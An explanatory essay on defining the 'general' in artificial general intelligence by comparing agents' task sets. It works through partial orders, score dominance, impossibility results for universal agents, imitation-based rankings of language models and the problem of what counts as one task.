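# Can "general" in artificial general intelligence be defined by comparing the sets of tasks agents can do?

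## What is being compared when one agent is called more general than another?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job or a small family of jobs. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also lists AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each ostensibly outperforms every human in its intended domain. People call these systems narrow, however strong they are, because they can't do tasks outside those domains, such as booking a flight or explaining a joke.

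Definitions of AGI therefore mention a range of tasks but tend not to specify it. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, gave an early definition of AGI as AI systems that can stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded definition that refers to a "wide range" of non-physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that the DeepMind proposal specifies neither the tasks nor how many of them a system must be able to do to count as general rather than narrow. Morris told the magazine that researchers are still looking for the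 right tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, notes that definitions of this kind don't specify the battery of tests, the rule for combining the results, or the condition for success. Whoever claims to have built AGI chooses all three, and can add or remove tasks afterwards. The framework grants that measurement is easy once someone has made these choices. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also grants that such definitions point to something observable, but objects that the list of tasks never ends and that "comparable to a competent human" has no fixed meaning across tasks.

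The range of tasks used to define AGI has changed over the years. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and get into fights. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks and came to cover cognitive ones, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Because the definitions changed, a machine could have come closer to counting as AGI without gaining any new abilities.

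A "human-level" standard has the advantage that people exist and can be tested, but *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects it on two grounds. First, there is no agreed human to compare with. Second, people are not general in any formal sense, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine, and their strengths reflect the natural and cultural surroundings to which they adapted. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a definition can take the human range as its target without claiming that the range covers everything. Such a definition still has to specify the range. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this with a collection of tasks, weighted to produce a score, but concedes that its underlying picture of intelligence is not exhaustive and that its weights are one of many possible configurations.

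### How "general" entered artificial intelligence

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. All its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). Newell and his partners did not want to keep building a separate program for each task, and in 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell later called GPS "the first program to have pretensions to generality" because it kept the machinery for solving problems separate from the description of any particular problem.

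The General Problem Solver (GPS) compared the current situation with the goal, found the most important difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, so GPS would choose a flight. The traveller can't board yet because he or she has no ticket and isn't at the airport. GPS would treat each of these obstacles as a new problem and apply the same method to it. The same procedure works on a number puzzle when it is given a different set of situations and actions. But a programmer had to supply the situations and actions each time, and deciding what to include is often a large part of solving a problem.

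John McCarthy, another founder of the field, put the demand differently. His draft for the 1971 Turing Award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), contrasts work on chess and theorem proving with the aim of a general artificial intelligence that could tackle any problem a human can do. The lecture never appeared in print. McCarthy returned to the subject in the published *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) and judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He thought GPS had failed as a general problem solver because problems do not in general come in the form it required. He also described MYCIN, a medical program that used many rules to infer from symptoms and laboratory tests which bacterium was causing an illness. MYCIN could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

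Newell and McCarthy used "general" differently. GPS was general in that its method did not depend on the subject, whereas McCarthy's draft required a system to solve a range of problems. McCarthy describes how a researcher named Friedberg represented behaviour as a computer program and had a system learn by making random changes to it. The representation was completely general, because a program can express any behaviour a computer is capable of, but the system learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. A universal method or notation is at most a reason to hope that a system will succeed at a wide range of tasks, while task-based definitions of AGI require that it actually does.

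The ambition survived in projects such as Soar, a design for the fixed machinery underlying intelligent behaviour. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) describe the ultimate goal of such work as a system that can perform "the full range of cognitive tasks" and learn about all aspects of them. Most AI research turned to particular problems instead. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Mitchell sees the new name as an attempt to recover the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working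 in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative because it implied that everybody else's research was of minor importance.

Goertzel had his own reservation about the word "general". He writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, but that some systems can be more general than others. If he is right, "general" has to be defined in terms of "more general than", and calling a system "general" is shorthand for saying that it ranks high enough in some comparison. The meaning of "general" then depends heavily on what is being compared.

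### Agents, tasks and profiles

An agent here is any system that attempts tasks, such as a person, a crow, a chess program or a hospital team. Many writers on AI use the word more strictly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, reserve it for systems that pursue complex goals across multiple domains with limited external control. The looser sense suits this question better because requiring multiple domains would build some generality into the definition of an agent.

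A task is a situation together with a rule that scores what the agent does in it, under stated limits on resources. For example, "Mend this tyre with this kit in half an hour, and score ten if it is still hard tomorrow morning" is a task, but "mending a puncture" is too vague to be one. The limits matter because a person with a week and a good manual can do many things that they would fail to do in half an hour.

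Suppose three neighbours each attempt four household jobs, and a judge marks every attempt out of ten.

| | Mend a puncture | Cook dinner for six | Put up a shelf | Fill in a tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Carla, a joiner | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Each row is a profile, the list of one agent's scores on each task. A pass mark is the score at which a task counts as done. With a pass mark of six, Ana can do all four tasks, Ben can do three and Carla can do one. The tasks on which an agent reaches the pass mark make up its task set. A task set contains less information than a profile. It shows that Carla can put up a shelf, but not that she does it far better than Ana.

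That lost fact is the difference between breadth and depth. Breadth is how many kinds of task an agent can do, and depth is how well it does each of them. Ana has breadth, while Carla has depth in one kind of task. Deep Blue resembles Carla, since it beats almost everyone in one column and scores zero in the rest. An assistant could also have the opposite profile, handling a hundred kinds of request, all at a beginner's level.

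The DeepMind proposal grades performance in steps, from "emerging" up to "superhuman", and separately classes each system as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality, like performance, comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify and test AI agents, they propose five levels of generality, of which the fourth covers the majority of human cognitive task domains and the fifth covers all of them. A graded scale is surely closer to how people talk. But identifying a majority requires counting domains, and the count depends on where one domain stops and the next begins. Ana's tax return shows that she covers one domain if all paperwork is a single domain, but if tax, insurance and planning permission are separate domains, she may cover all three or only one.

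An agent's breadth also depends on how well it must do a task for that task to count. If the pass mark in the table is raised to nine, Ana and Ben can do nothing, while Carla, the specialist, can still put up a shelf and so has the largest task set of the three. People who call a system "general" assume some such standard, usually without stating it.

### Orders that leave some pairs unranked

A total order is a ranking in which any two things can be compared. Height ranks people this way, because for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall.

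People can also be ranked by the languages they speak, with one person placed above another if he or she speaks every language the other speaks and at least one more. Someone who speaks French, Spanish and Italian ranks above someone who speaks only French and Spanish, who ranks above someone who speaks only French. These three can be put in a single order, just as they could be by height. But someone who speaks only Mandarin ranks neither above nor below any of them, because she has no language in common with them. She is incomparable with each of the three, and a ranking that allows incomparable pairs is called a partial order.

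Being incomparable is different from being tied. If two people are equally tall and one grows by a centimetre, the tie breaks. If the speaker of French and Spanish learns German, he can do more than before but still can't be ranked against the Mandarin speaker. He would rank above her only if he also learned Mandarin. Counting languages would produce a winner, but only by treating all languages as equally valuable, which the original rule does not require.

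In the table of neighbours, Ana outscores Ben at every job, so Ben can't come out ahead however we weigh shelves against tax returns. Ben and Carla each do something better than the other, so which of them is "better around the house" depends on what needs doing. Real agents also trade one ability for another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, and that there can be trade-offs between abilities in machines too. She concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Her examples are evidence against an agent that is best at everything, but they don't rule out one agent being more general than another, just as the example of the Mandarin speaker doesn't rule out three languages being an improvement on two.

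One natural proposal is that an agent is more general than another if it can do every task the other can and at least one more. This rule is attractive because it doesn't require a view about how much each task matters. However, it fails to rank some agents that people would rank easily. Deep Blue can beat Kasparov at chess, which a ten-year-old can't do. But the ten-year-old can read a story, tie her shoes and make a sandwich, and Deep Blue can't do any of these. The rule therefore makes them incomparable, although almost anyone would call the child more general.

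This matters more for AGI, because the term is supposed to mark a line that a system has either crossed or not. A line is easy to draw on a total order, as with a minimum height for a fairground ride. On a partial order, one can still define an AGI as any agent that can do everything a person can do. That definition is coherent, but it excludes a machine that can do everything except some trivial task, and softening "everything" to "most things" brings back the counting that the rule was meant to avoid. Can "more general" be read as an order of this kind at all? And if a large share of agents are unranked against one another and against people, what would "AGI" refer to?

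## How does comparing task sets put agents in order?

The comparison uses a fixed pool of tasks and a pass mark. An agent A's task set, written S(A), is the set of tasks in the pool on which A reaches the pass mark. Agent A is at least as general as agent B when S(A) contains S(B), meaning A can do every task B can. If A can also do a task that B can't, A is strictly more general.

Real agents succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so we need a rule for when an agent "can do" a task. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, a report on measuring generality, sets a threshold on an agent's expected result. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a threshold of 0.7 means that an agent can do the task if it would get it right at least 70% of the time. The same threshold has to apply to both agents. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, similarly requires any comparison of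 intelligent systems to use a shared scope of tasks and a fixed level of skill across them.

The relation has two properties that any ranking needs. It is reflexive, meaning that every agent is at least as general as itself, because every set is a subset of itself. It is also transitive. If A can do everything B can, and B can do everything C can, then A can do everything C can, so A is at least as general as C.

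This isn't quite a partial order yet, because two different agents can each be at least as general as the other. Two pocket calculators from different makers, for example, may have exactly the same task set. The usual remedy is to treat all agents with the same task set as a single entry. Two entries whose task sets contain each other must then be the same entry, so the relation is a partial order.

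### Four agents and five tasks

Take a pool of five tasks, a to e, and four agents with these task sets: P = {a, b, c}, Q = {a, b}, R = {c, d} and T = {a, b, c, d}. The four agents form six pairs to compare.

| Pair | Only the first can do | Only the second can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | c | nothing | P above Q |
| T and P | d | nothing | T above P |
| T and Q | c, d | nothing | T above Q |
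| T and R | a, b | nothing | T above R |
| P and R | a, b | d | unranked |
| Q and R | a, b | c, d | unranked |

Mathematicians draw such an order as a Hasse diagram. T goes at the top, with lines down to P and R, and another line goes from P down to Q. T and Q need no direct line because they are already connected through P. An agent ranks above any agent you can reach from it by moving only downwards. Getting from P to R means going up to T and down again, so P and R are unranked. R's height relative to P and Q has no meaning, so R could be drawn level with either of them or below both.

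P can do three tasks and R only two, but the number of tasks doesn't affect the order. Task e doesn't affect it either, because none of the four agents can do e. A fifth agent that could do only e would be unranked against all four, including T.

The order depends on which tasks are in the pool. If we delete task d, R can do only c, and P ranks above R. Adding tasks can turn a ranked pair into an unranked one but never the reverse, because each agent in an unranked pair can still do a task that the other can't. Testing agents on few enough tasks can therefore always produce a tidy ranking.

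### Using scores instead of passes

Comparing whole profiles instead of task sets gives an order that reflects how well each agent does each task. A weakly dominates B if A scores at least as high as B on every task, and dominates B if it also scores higher on at least one. Of the three neighbours described earlier, Ana dominates Ben, but neither Ana nor Carla, the joiner, dominates the other.

A weakly dominates B exactly when A's task set contains B's at every possible pass mark. If A weakly dominates B, then A scores at least as high as B on every task, so A reaches any pass mark that B reaches. If A does not weakly dominate B, then B outscores A on some task. When the pass mark equals B's score on that task, B passes and A fails, so A's task set does not contain B's.

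Containment at one pass mark is much weaker evidence, because the order can change with the mark. Ana is strictly more general than Carla at a pass mark of six, incomparable with her at seven and strictly less general at nine. Anyone who claims that one agent is more general than another at some pass mark should also report how the two compare at other marks.

Dominance avoids this problem but leaves more pairs of agents unranked. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) considers one agent that scores 1.0 on one task and 0 on another, and a second agent that scores 0.5 on both. Their averages are the same, so ranking by average score treats them as equally intelligent. Dominance leaves them unranked, which seems more accurate because their scores differ on both tasks.

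### Teams and unions

Suppose Q and R form a team, with a dispatcher who always sends each task to a member who can do it. The team's task set is the union of the members' sets, {a, b, c, d}, so the team is exactly as general as T. The team ranks above both Q and R. No less general agent does, because any agent at least as general as both must be able to do all four tasks. Hernández-Orallo mentions a practical example, a competition for programs that play many different video games. Different algorithms did best on different games, so combining such algorithms in a portfolio works well.

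The perfect dispatcher is a strong assumption. Suppose a member succeeds at a task 70% of the time, just meeting the threshold, and the dispatcher picks that member 95% of the time and otherwise picks one that fails. The team then succeeds 66.5% of the time, so it can't do a task that one of its members can. *Raven* (2026), a design for combining AI agents, makes this point about its own theorem. Two agents that can each read only one of two necessary inputs can together do a task that neither can do alone. But the team ranks above its members in the inclusion order only if it can also do everything they could, which requires a dispatcher that preserves their reliability.

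For some collections of tasks, no program can dispatch every task to an agent that can do it. In the theory of inductive inference, a learner reads the values of an unknown function one by one and has to settle on a program that computes it. One learner can handle every function whose values are all zero from some point on, by guessing that only zeros will follow the values it has seen. Another can handle every function whose first value is the code number of a program for that function, since it only has to read the number. No single learner can handle both kinds. This is a standard example of the non-union theorem, which says that two classes of functions may each be learnable when their union is not. *Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations* (2020) extends the theorem to other settings. Ambainis's *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* reports a similar result for learners that get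 only one guess. Teams of three such learners, with at least two succeeding on each function, can learn collections that no single deterministic learner can.

So the union of two task sets always exists as a set, but there may be no single computable agent that has it.

### Why nothing computable sits at the top

An agent at the top of the order could do everything any agent can do. In the example, a team of T and someone who can do e would qualify. If the pool contains every task a computer program can specify, no computable agent qualifies.

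In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves that no computable predictor can do every prediction task that other computable predictors can do. Each task is a sequence of zeros and ones, and an agent succeeds if from some point onwards it always predicts the next digit correctly. For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier digits, so p gets every digit wrong. The sequence is still computable, because producing it only requires running p and flipping its predictions. Another agent can run the same computation and predict every digit, so it can do a task that p can't.

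The construction also yields an improved version of p. The new predictor follows the sequence p fails to learn for as long as the digits match it, and switches to p as soon as they differ. It learns that sequence as well as everything p could learn, so every predictor has another strictly above it in the order. But Legg shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate must itself be at least roughly n bits long.

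The problem is worse for agents that act and receive rewards. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare the rewards that policies, which are complete rules for what to do after any history, earn in all computable environments. They prove that no policy dominates any other. Even an excellent policy doesn't dominate a terrible one, because there is an environment where the terrible one earns more reward. This environment leads up to a situation in which the two policies first act differently, then gives the maximum reward forever to any agent that does what the terrible policy does, and nothing to any other agent.

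These results differ because Legg's predictors can recover from mistakes, while a single action in Leike and Hutter's environments can forfeit all later reward. A predictor can get any finite number of digits wrong and still succeed, so trying an extra sequence first does no harm. Restricting the pool to simple environments doesn't restore the order, since Leike and Hutter's proof needs only environments with a finite number of states. Ranking any agents by dominance requires excluding environments built to punish a particular agent, and that requires a view about which tasks belong in the pool.

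### Does doing more tasks mean being more general?

Suppose one calculator can add two whole numbers of up to six digits each, and a newer model can handle up to seven. If each sum is a task, the newer model can do about 99 trillion more tasks, all near-copies of the old ones. Inclusion ranks it as strictly more general, just as it would if the newer model could also translate Portuguese. The ranking shows that an agent can do more tasks, but not whether they are more varied, which is a large part of what people mean by "general". Treating near-copies as a single task would help, but it needs a rule for deciding where one task stops and the next begins.

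The best reply is to claim only that an agent is at least as general as another if it can do all the same tasks. The new calculator can do everything the old one could, so it would be strange to call it less general, whatever "general" means. Inclusion is then a constraint on measures of generality. A measure may give seven-digit sums a lot of weight, a little or none, but it may not rank an agent below another whose every task it can do. This weaker claim no longer lets us call an agent with a larger task set strictly more general, unless the extra tasks differ enough from the old ones.

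Even the weaker claim conflicts with one common use of "general". Hernández-Orallo compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on five tasks with an agent that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the first intuitively seems more general because its scores are more even. Dominance doesn't contradict this, since it leaves the pair unranked. But an agent that scores 1 on four tasks and 0.75 on the fifth dominates an agent that scores 0.75 on all five, although its scores are less even. Someone who uses "general" to mean "even" would have to say that an agent becomes less general by improving at four tasks and getting worse at none. It seems better to say that the agent has become lopsided, and one can measure evenness separately from how much an agent can do.

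### Published orderings

Several writers have proposed relations of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes human intelligence as "significantly more generally applicable" than a chimpanzee's. People can learn a far wider variety of subjects, including many that evolution never prepared them for. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that an intelligence is more general to the extent that it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. It contrasts Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with the algorithms behind AlphaGo, which turned out to play excellent chess as well as Go. A version of those algorithms also excelled at Atari video games.

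That example looks like inclusion, provided that the agent is the algorithm together with its training, since a copy trained only on Go can't play chess. The comparison with animals fits less well. People can outdo a falcon at flying and a sperm whale at diving, but only inside machines, so whether the human task set contains the falcon's depends on which tools the resource budget includes. There are also tasks that no amount of versatility will solve. Yudkowsky's example uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a text in such a way that nobody knows how to recover the text from it. Suppose someone picks a long random string, publishes its hash, and writes a program that can only print the string. The program can do something that no person can, so inclusion leaves it unranked against the whole human species, though Yudkowsky plainly means to rank people above it. His relation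 compares how wide two ranges are, and the companion page acknowledges that it lacks the way of quantifying challenges and environments needed to make this a formal definition.

*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a partial order. According to its abstract, general intelligence is a function of success over regions of increasing sensory complexity, and the order rests on "cognitive equivalence, specialization, and scope expansion". Scope expansion sounds close to adding tasks to a task set, but the abstract also refers to the uniformity of success within the scope, which inclusion ignores. The paper's main conclusion is that a judge can assess another system efficiently and reliably only if the two overlap enough in what they sense and how they interpret it. An earlier preprint, *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity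 of Agents* (2025), argued that without such proximity nobody can rank agents both accurately and efficiently. The inclusion order is also hard to establish, because proving that A's task set contains B's requires checking every task B can do, although a single task can disprove it.

A third proposal does not use lists of tasks. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) generalises the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. An instance of agent B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another instance of B or agent A pretending to be B, then guesses which it is. If B is right no more than half the time, plus a small allowance, A ranks at least as high as B. The idea is that A can do everything B can, as far as B can tell.

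Two agents can be incomparable under this definition, because each may be able to detect the other's imitation, and then neither ranks at least as high as the other. Mitropolsky's claim that any two agents are always comparable therefore doesn't follow. Incomparable pairs also occur in practice. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues ran the test on nine language models available in April 2026 (*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged correctly about 76% of the time when the other was the imitator, so they are incomparable with any allowance below 26 percentage points.

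Transitivity means that if A can imitate B, and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. This is hard to prove because A has only been shown to withstand B's questions, and C may ask better ones. In the original post, Mitropolsky calls transitivity "tricky to prove" and establishes it only for a special class of agents. The later paper proves it under several conditions. The most demanding is that B, when acting as judge, sometimes tells its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. The rarer this is, the weaker the guarantee. If B does it one time in ten, an allowance of 2 percentage points for A against B adds 20 points to the allowance for A against C, which can be at most 50.

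Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current models meet these conditions, and their results suggest that the relation isn't transitive for these models. With no allowance, the strictest setting, A ranked at least as high as C in just under 60% of the cases where A ranked at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Some of the failures may be noise, since most pairings had only 25 trials of each kind. A larger allowance raises the figure, but mainly because every model eventually counts as at least as high as every other. Inclusion is transitive without any such conditions, so a comparison that does without a list of tasks loses that guarantee.

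The test also picks up things other than ability. An agent may fail because it has never met its target. If every instance of B knows a password, A can't pass without it, however capable A is. The paper therefore includes a variant in which A may question a specimen of B beforehand. Style also affects the results. Of the trials with a probe that the researchers could classify, 88.5% included questions about identity, style or similar signs, and only 7.2% tested substance alone. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore style and identity, the share of imitations it caught fell from 55% to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 96% to 28% for Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model. Telling Claude to ask hard questions raised Qwen's figure back to 60%. Qwen's abilities didn't change, so its rank against Claude depends heavily on how well Claude examines it.

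## What counts as one task, and how can a set of tasks be measured?

Comparing task sets requires a pool of tasks, and someone has to decide what counts as one task in that pool. "Translate a letter" could mean one particular letter or any letter, with or without a dictionary, by tonight or by next month. Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the reading, so the comparison must specify the task exactly.

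### From "translate a letter" to a formal task

*The Relativity of AGI* defines a task as an environment together with a scoring function. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given what the agent has observed and done so far. For the letter, the environment first shows the English text. If the agent looks up a word, the environment returns the dictionary entry, and if the agent hands in a translation, the episode ends. The scoring function turns the complete record of observations and actions into a number, usually between 0 and 1, such as the share of the letter's sentences that a bilingual judge accepts. Because the function applies to the whole record, not just the final translation, it can also deduct marks if the agent shows the letter to a stranger.

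The paper separately states a resource budget, which limits computation, memory, samples or attempts, clock time and calls to outside tools. Each task has its own budget, so the limits can differ between tasks. An agent's performance is its expected score within these limits, averaged over chance events in the environment and in its own behaviour. The last component is a pass mark for this expected score.

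*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which changing the time budget changes whether an agent succeeds. The agent drives a frictionless vehicle from position 2 to position 10 and controls only how fast it burns fuel. It starts with 10 joules of energy and has five seconds to arrive. An agent that burns 0.15 joules per second arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left, so it fails. If the deadline were ten seconds, it would pass by driving the same way.

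We still have to say which letter the agent must translate. If the task always used the same letter, an agent that knew no Spanish could pass by printing a stored translation. Hernández-Orallo (2018) illustrates this with division in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. An agent that always prints "2" can pass a task consisting only of 6/3, or only of 1252/626. Only a task that draws from many divisions requires the agent to divide. The paper's translation task likewise draws English texts at random from a large collection and asks for Spanish versions. The pass mark then applies to the average over all draws, so an agent can translate a few letters terribly and still pass.

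Pass marks also help when tasks are scored on different scales. If scores on one task run from 0 to 0.1 and scores on another run from 0.5 to 1, their average means very little. We can instead give each task its own pass mark and ask which tasks an agent passes.

### What makes a set of tasks measurable

If the pool of tasks is finite, we can count the tasks an agent can do. If it is infinite, two agents may each be able to do infinitely many tasks, and we can't tell by counting which can do more. To say that an agent can do "half the tasks", we need a way to measure the size of a set of tasks.

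We start with a family of tasks, such as all tasks of translating letters of up to ten pages, and choose which of its subsets will have a size. If a subset has a size, its complement must have one too. If every subset in a countable list (one whose entries we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on) has a size, their union must also have one. Mathematicians call a collection of subsets that meets these conditions a sigma-algebra.

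These two rules cover the sets we need to compare agents. The tasks an agent fails are the complement of its task set. The tasks a team can do, given a perfect dispatcher, are the union of its members' task sets. We get the tasks that agent A can do and agent B can't by taking the union of B's task set and the complement of A's, then taking the complement of the result.

All this assumes that the collection contains each agent's task set. It does if the agent's score is a measurable function of the task, meaning that for any number x, the collection contains the set of tasks on which the agent scores at least x. When x is the pass mark, that set is the agent's task set.

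These conditions exclude nothing if every task can be written down. *The Relativity of AGI* assumes that every task has a finite description in zeros and ones. There are only countably many such descriptions, so there are only countably many tasks. We can then include every subset of tasks in the collection, and every score is a measurable function of the task. The conditions exclude sets only in families with a continuous range of tasks, such as one driving task for every possible starting position, and those sets are exotic.

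A measure assigns a size to each subset in the collection so that the sizes of subsets with no tasks in common add up. If the whole family has size 1, we can say that A can do 60% of the tasks and B 45%, even if neither task set contains the other. If one agent can do everything another can, its task set is at least as large under any measure. But the two sets have the same size if the extra tasks the first agent can do have size zero.

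Adding sizes is a substantial assumption. A client who needs an English letter translated into Spanish can't use someone who can only read English or someone who can only write Spanish, but a person who can do both may be able to translate it. A measure that adds sizes can only account for this by including translation as a further task with its own size. *The Relativity of AGI* treats combinations in roughly this way, with an operation that joins two tasks into a third. Competence at two tasks doesn't guarantee competence at their combination, so the paper's definition of AGI separately requires that an agent competent at both is usually also competent at the combination, given a moderately larger budget.

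A measure with a total of 1 also can't give the same weight to every task in an infinite numbered list. The weights would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero. Some tasks must therefore get more weight than others, and we have to choose how much. Drawing task descriptions at random doesn't avoid this choice, because several descriptions may specify the same task. If all descriptions of a given length are equally likely, a task with ten of them comes up ten times as often as a task with one.

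### Splitting and merging tasks

Suppose a pool contains three tasks: arithmetic, translating letters and interpreting phone calls. A calculator can do one and an interpreter can do two. If we split arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the calculator can do four tasks and the interpreter still only two. The split makes arithmetic count four times as much, so the calculator now ranks above the interpreter even though neither's abilities have changed.

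A measure avoids this if the sizes of the four new tasks add up to the size that arithmetic had before, so the calculator stays behind. But splitting can still change an agent's total. A child who can add and subtract but can't multiply or divide gets no credit when arithmetic is a single task, and gets credit for two of the four parts after the split.

Formal definitions of when two tests are equivalent don't necessarily help us count tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) treats two test batteries as equivalent if they differ only in such things as the order of the tasks, the units of resources or an increasing rescaling of the scores, which don't change the results of the evaluation. Splitting a task into several is not one of the permitted changes, so a battery with one arithmetic task is not equivalent to a battery with four.

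Inclusion and dominance are more stable, since the calculator and the interpreter are unranked both before and after the split. More generally, suppose we divide each task in a pool into parts. If the score on each whole task depends only on the scores on its parts, and doing better on a part never lowers the score on the whole, then two agents that are unranked on the whole tasks are also unranked on the parts.

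To prove this, suppose two agents are ranked on the parts, with A scoring at least as high as B on every part. If we replace B's part scores with A's one at a time, no replacement lowers a part score, so none lowers the score on the whole. After the last replacement, the score on the whole is A's, so A's score is at least as high as B's. The same argument applies to every whole task in the pool, so A and B are ranked on the whole tasks too. A pair that is unranked on the whole tasks therefore can't be ranked on the parts.

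Tied agents count as ranked here, since each scores at least as high as the other. Splitting tasks into parts may break a tie in favour of one agent, but it can't reverse a strict ranking. If A is strictly above B on the whole tasks, A is either still above B on the parts or unranked against it.

Splitting a test into its individual items can easily remove a ranking. Suppose two agents each get 90 items right on a 100-item test and have no mistakes in common. They tie on total score but are incomparable item by item, because each gets items right that the other gets wrong. A third agent that gets 95 items right ranks above both on total score. Item by item, it ranks above one of them only if that agent also missed all five items the third agent missed. Those five items can't belong to both sets of mistakes, so the third agent ranks above at most one of the others.

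Current benchmarks allow agents to be compared by their total score on each task or by the individual checks that make up that score. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test for AI assistants that handle bookings, orders and calendars, scores each task with a list of positively weighted checks. Passing one more check can't lower the total, so comparing agents check by check can leave more pairs unranked than comparing their totals, but never fewer.

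The condition that doing better on the parts never hurts the whole can fail when the parts share a limited resource, such as time. Suppose one translator takes an hour per page and scores 9 out of 10, while another takes twenty minutes and scores 7. With an hour allowed for each page, the slower translator ranks higher on every page. But if the task is to deliver a three-page letter in two hours, only the faster translator can do it, so splitting the letter into separately timed pages reverses the ranking.

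Pass marks can cause a similar reversal. Suppose an exam has three papers, each marked out of ten, with a pass mark of 6. Candidate A scores 6, 6 and 0, and candidate B scores 10, 5 and 5. A passes the first two papers and B passes only the first, so A has the larger task set. But if we merge the papers and average the marks, A fails with 4 and B passes with about 6.7. This is consistent with the result, because neither candidate scores at least as high as the other on every paper. For task sets, the result holds only if passing the whole depends solely on which parts the agent passes, as with a rule that a candidate must pass two of the three papers.

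Dividing tasks as finely as possible is no more neutral than dividing them coarsely. In Hernández-Orallo's example, we can split addition into sums that include a zero and all the others, or into sums with and without carrying, and continue until each task is a single sum such as 1 + 5. An agent can then memorise the answer to each task, so no individual task tests whether it can add.

### Does an ability belong to the agent or to its surroundings?

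*Extended Intelligence* argues that success at a task depends on both the agent and its context, whereas a task set attributes success to the agent alone. The paper gives the example of three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to get from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan. He turns at random, but the regular street grid eventually gets him there. Notto makes the same trip much faster because he uses a notebook to find his way. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't get back to his car. All three have the same impairment, so the differences come from the notebook, the streets and the woods.

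The paper reasons that anything with an ability would succeed if the right occasion arose. Otto would not find the museum without the street grid, so the ability can't belong to Otto alone. One objection is that a plant can't produce oxygen without carbon dioxide, yet nobody concludes that carbon dioxide is part of the plant. The paper calls this problem "profound" and replies that we should leave out anything the agent needs for many types of task. The oxygen Otto breathes is then background, but his notebook is part of the system that navigates. This reply seems to leave out too much, because a phone or a shared language also helps with many types of task and so would be background too, even though the paper gives language and technology as examples of context.

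The argument matters for task sets even if we reject its conclusion about what has the ability, because context also changes the task. A maths exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one. There is also no simple formal rule for telling tasks apart. The paper considers the rule that two tasks differ if the mathematical description of one can't be reduced to that of the other. But one task can have several descriptions, and two descriptions may agree in every situation anyone has encountered. Different tasks can also share a description. For example, splitting a restaurant bill and dividing medicine into doses require the same calculation. The paper concludes that intelligence can't be compared across agents and contexts, and that AGI in the strict sense is impossible.

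A natural response is to include the context in the task. "Reach the museum from this hotel within an hour, using this notebook" and "reach the museum from this hotel within an hour, without notes" are then different tasks, so Otto may pass one and fail the other without contradiction. The budget in *The Relativity of AGI* already covers tools, and other definitions include more of the context. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) makes fixed background information one of the six components of a task. In *VibeLifeBench*, each task specifies which of 22 services are available and gives the agent a user's preferences, rules about what it is authorised to do, and a handbook.

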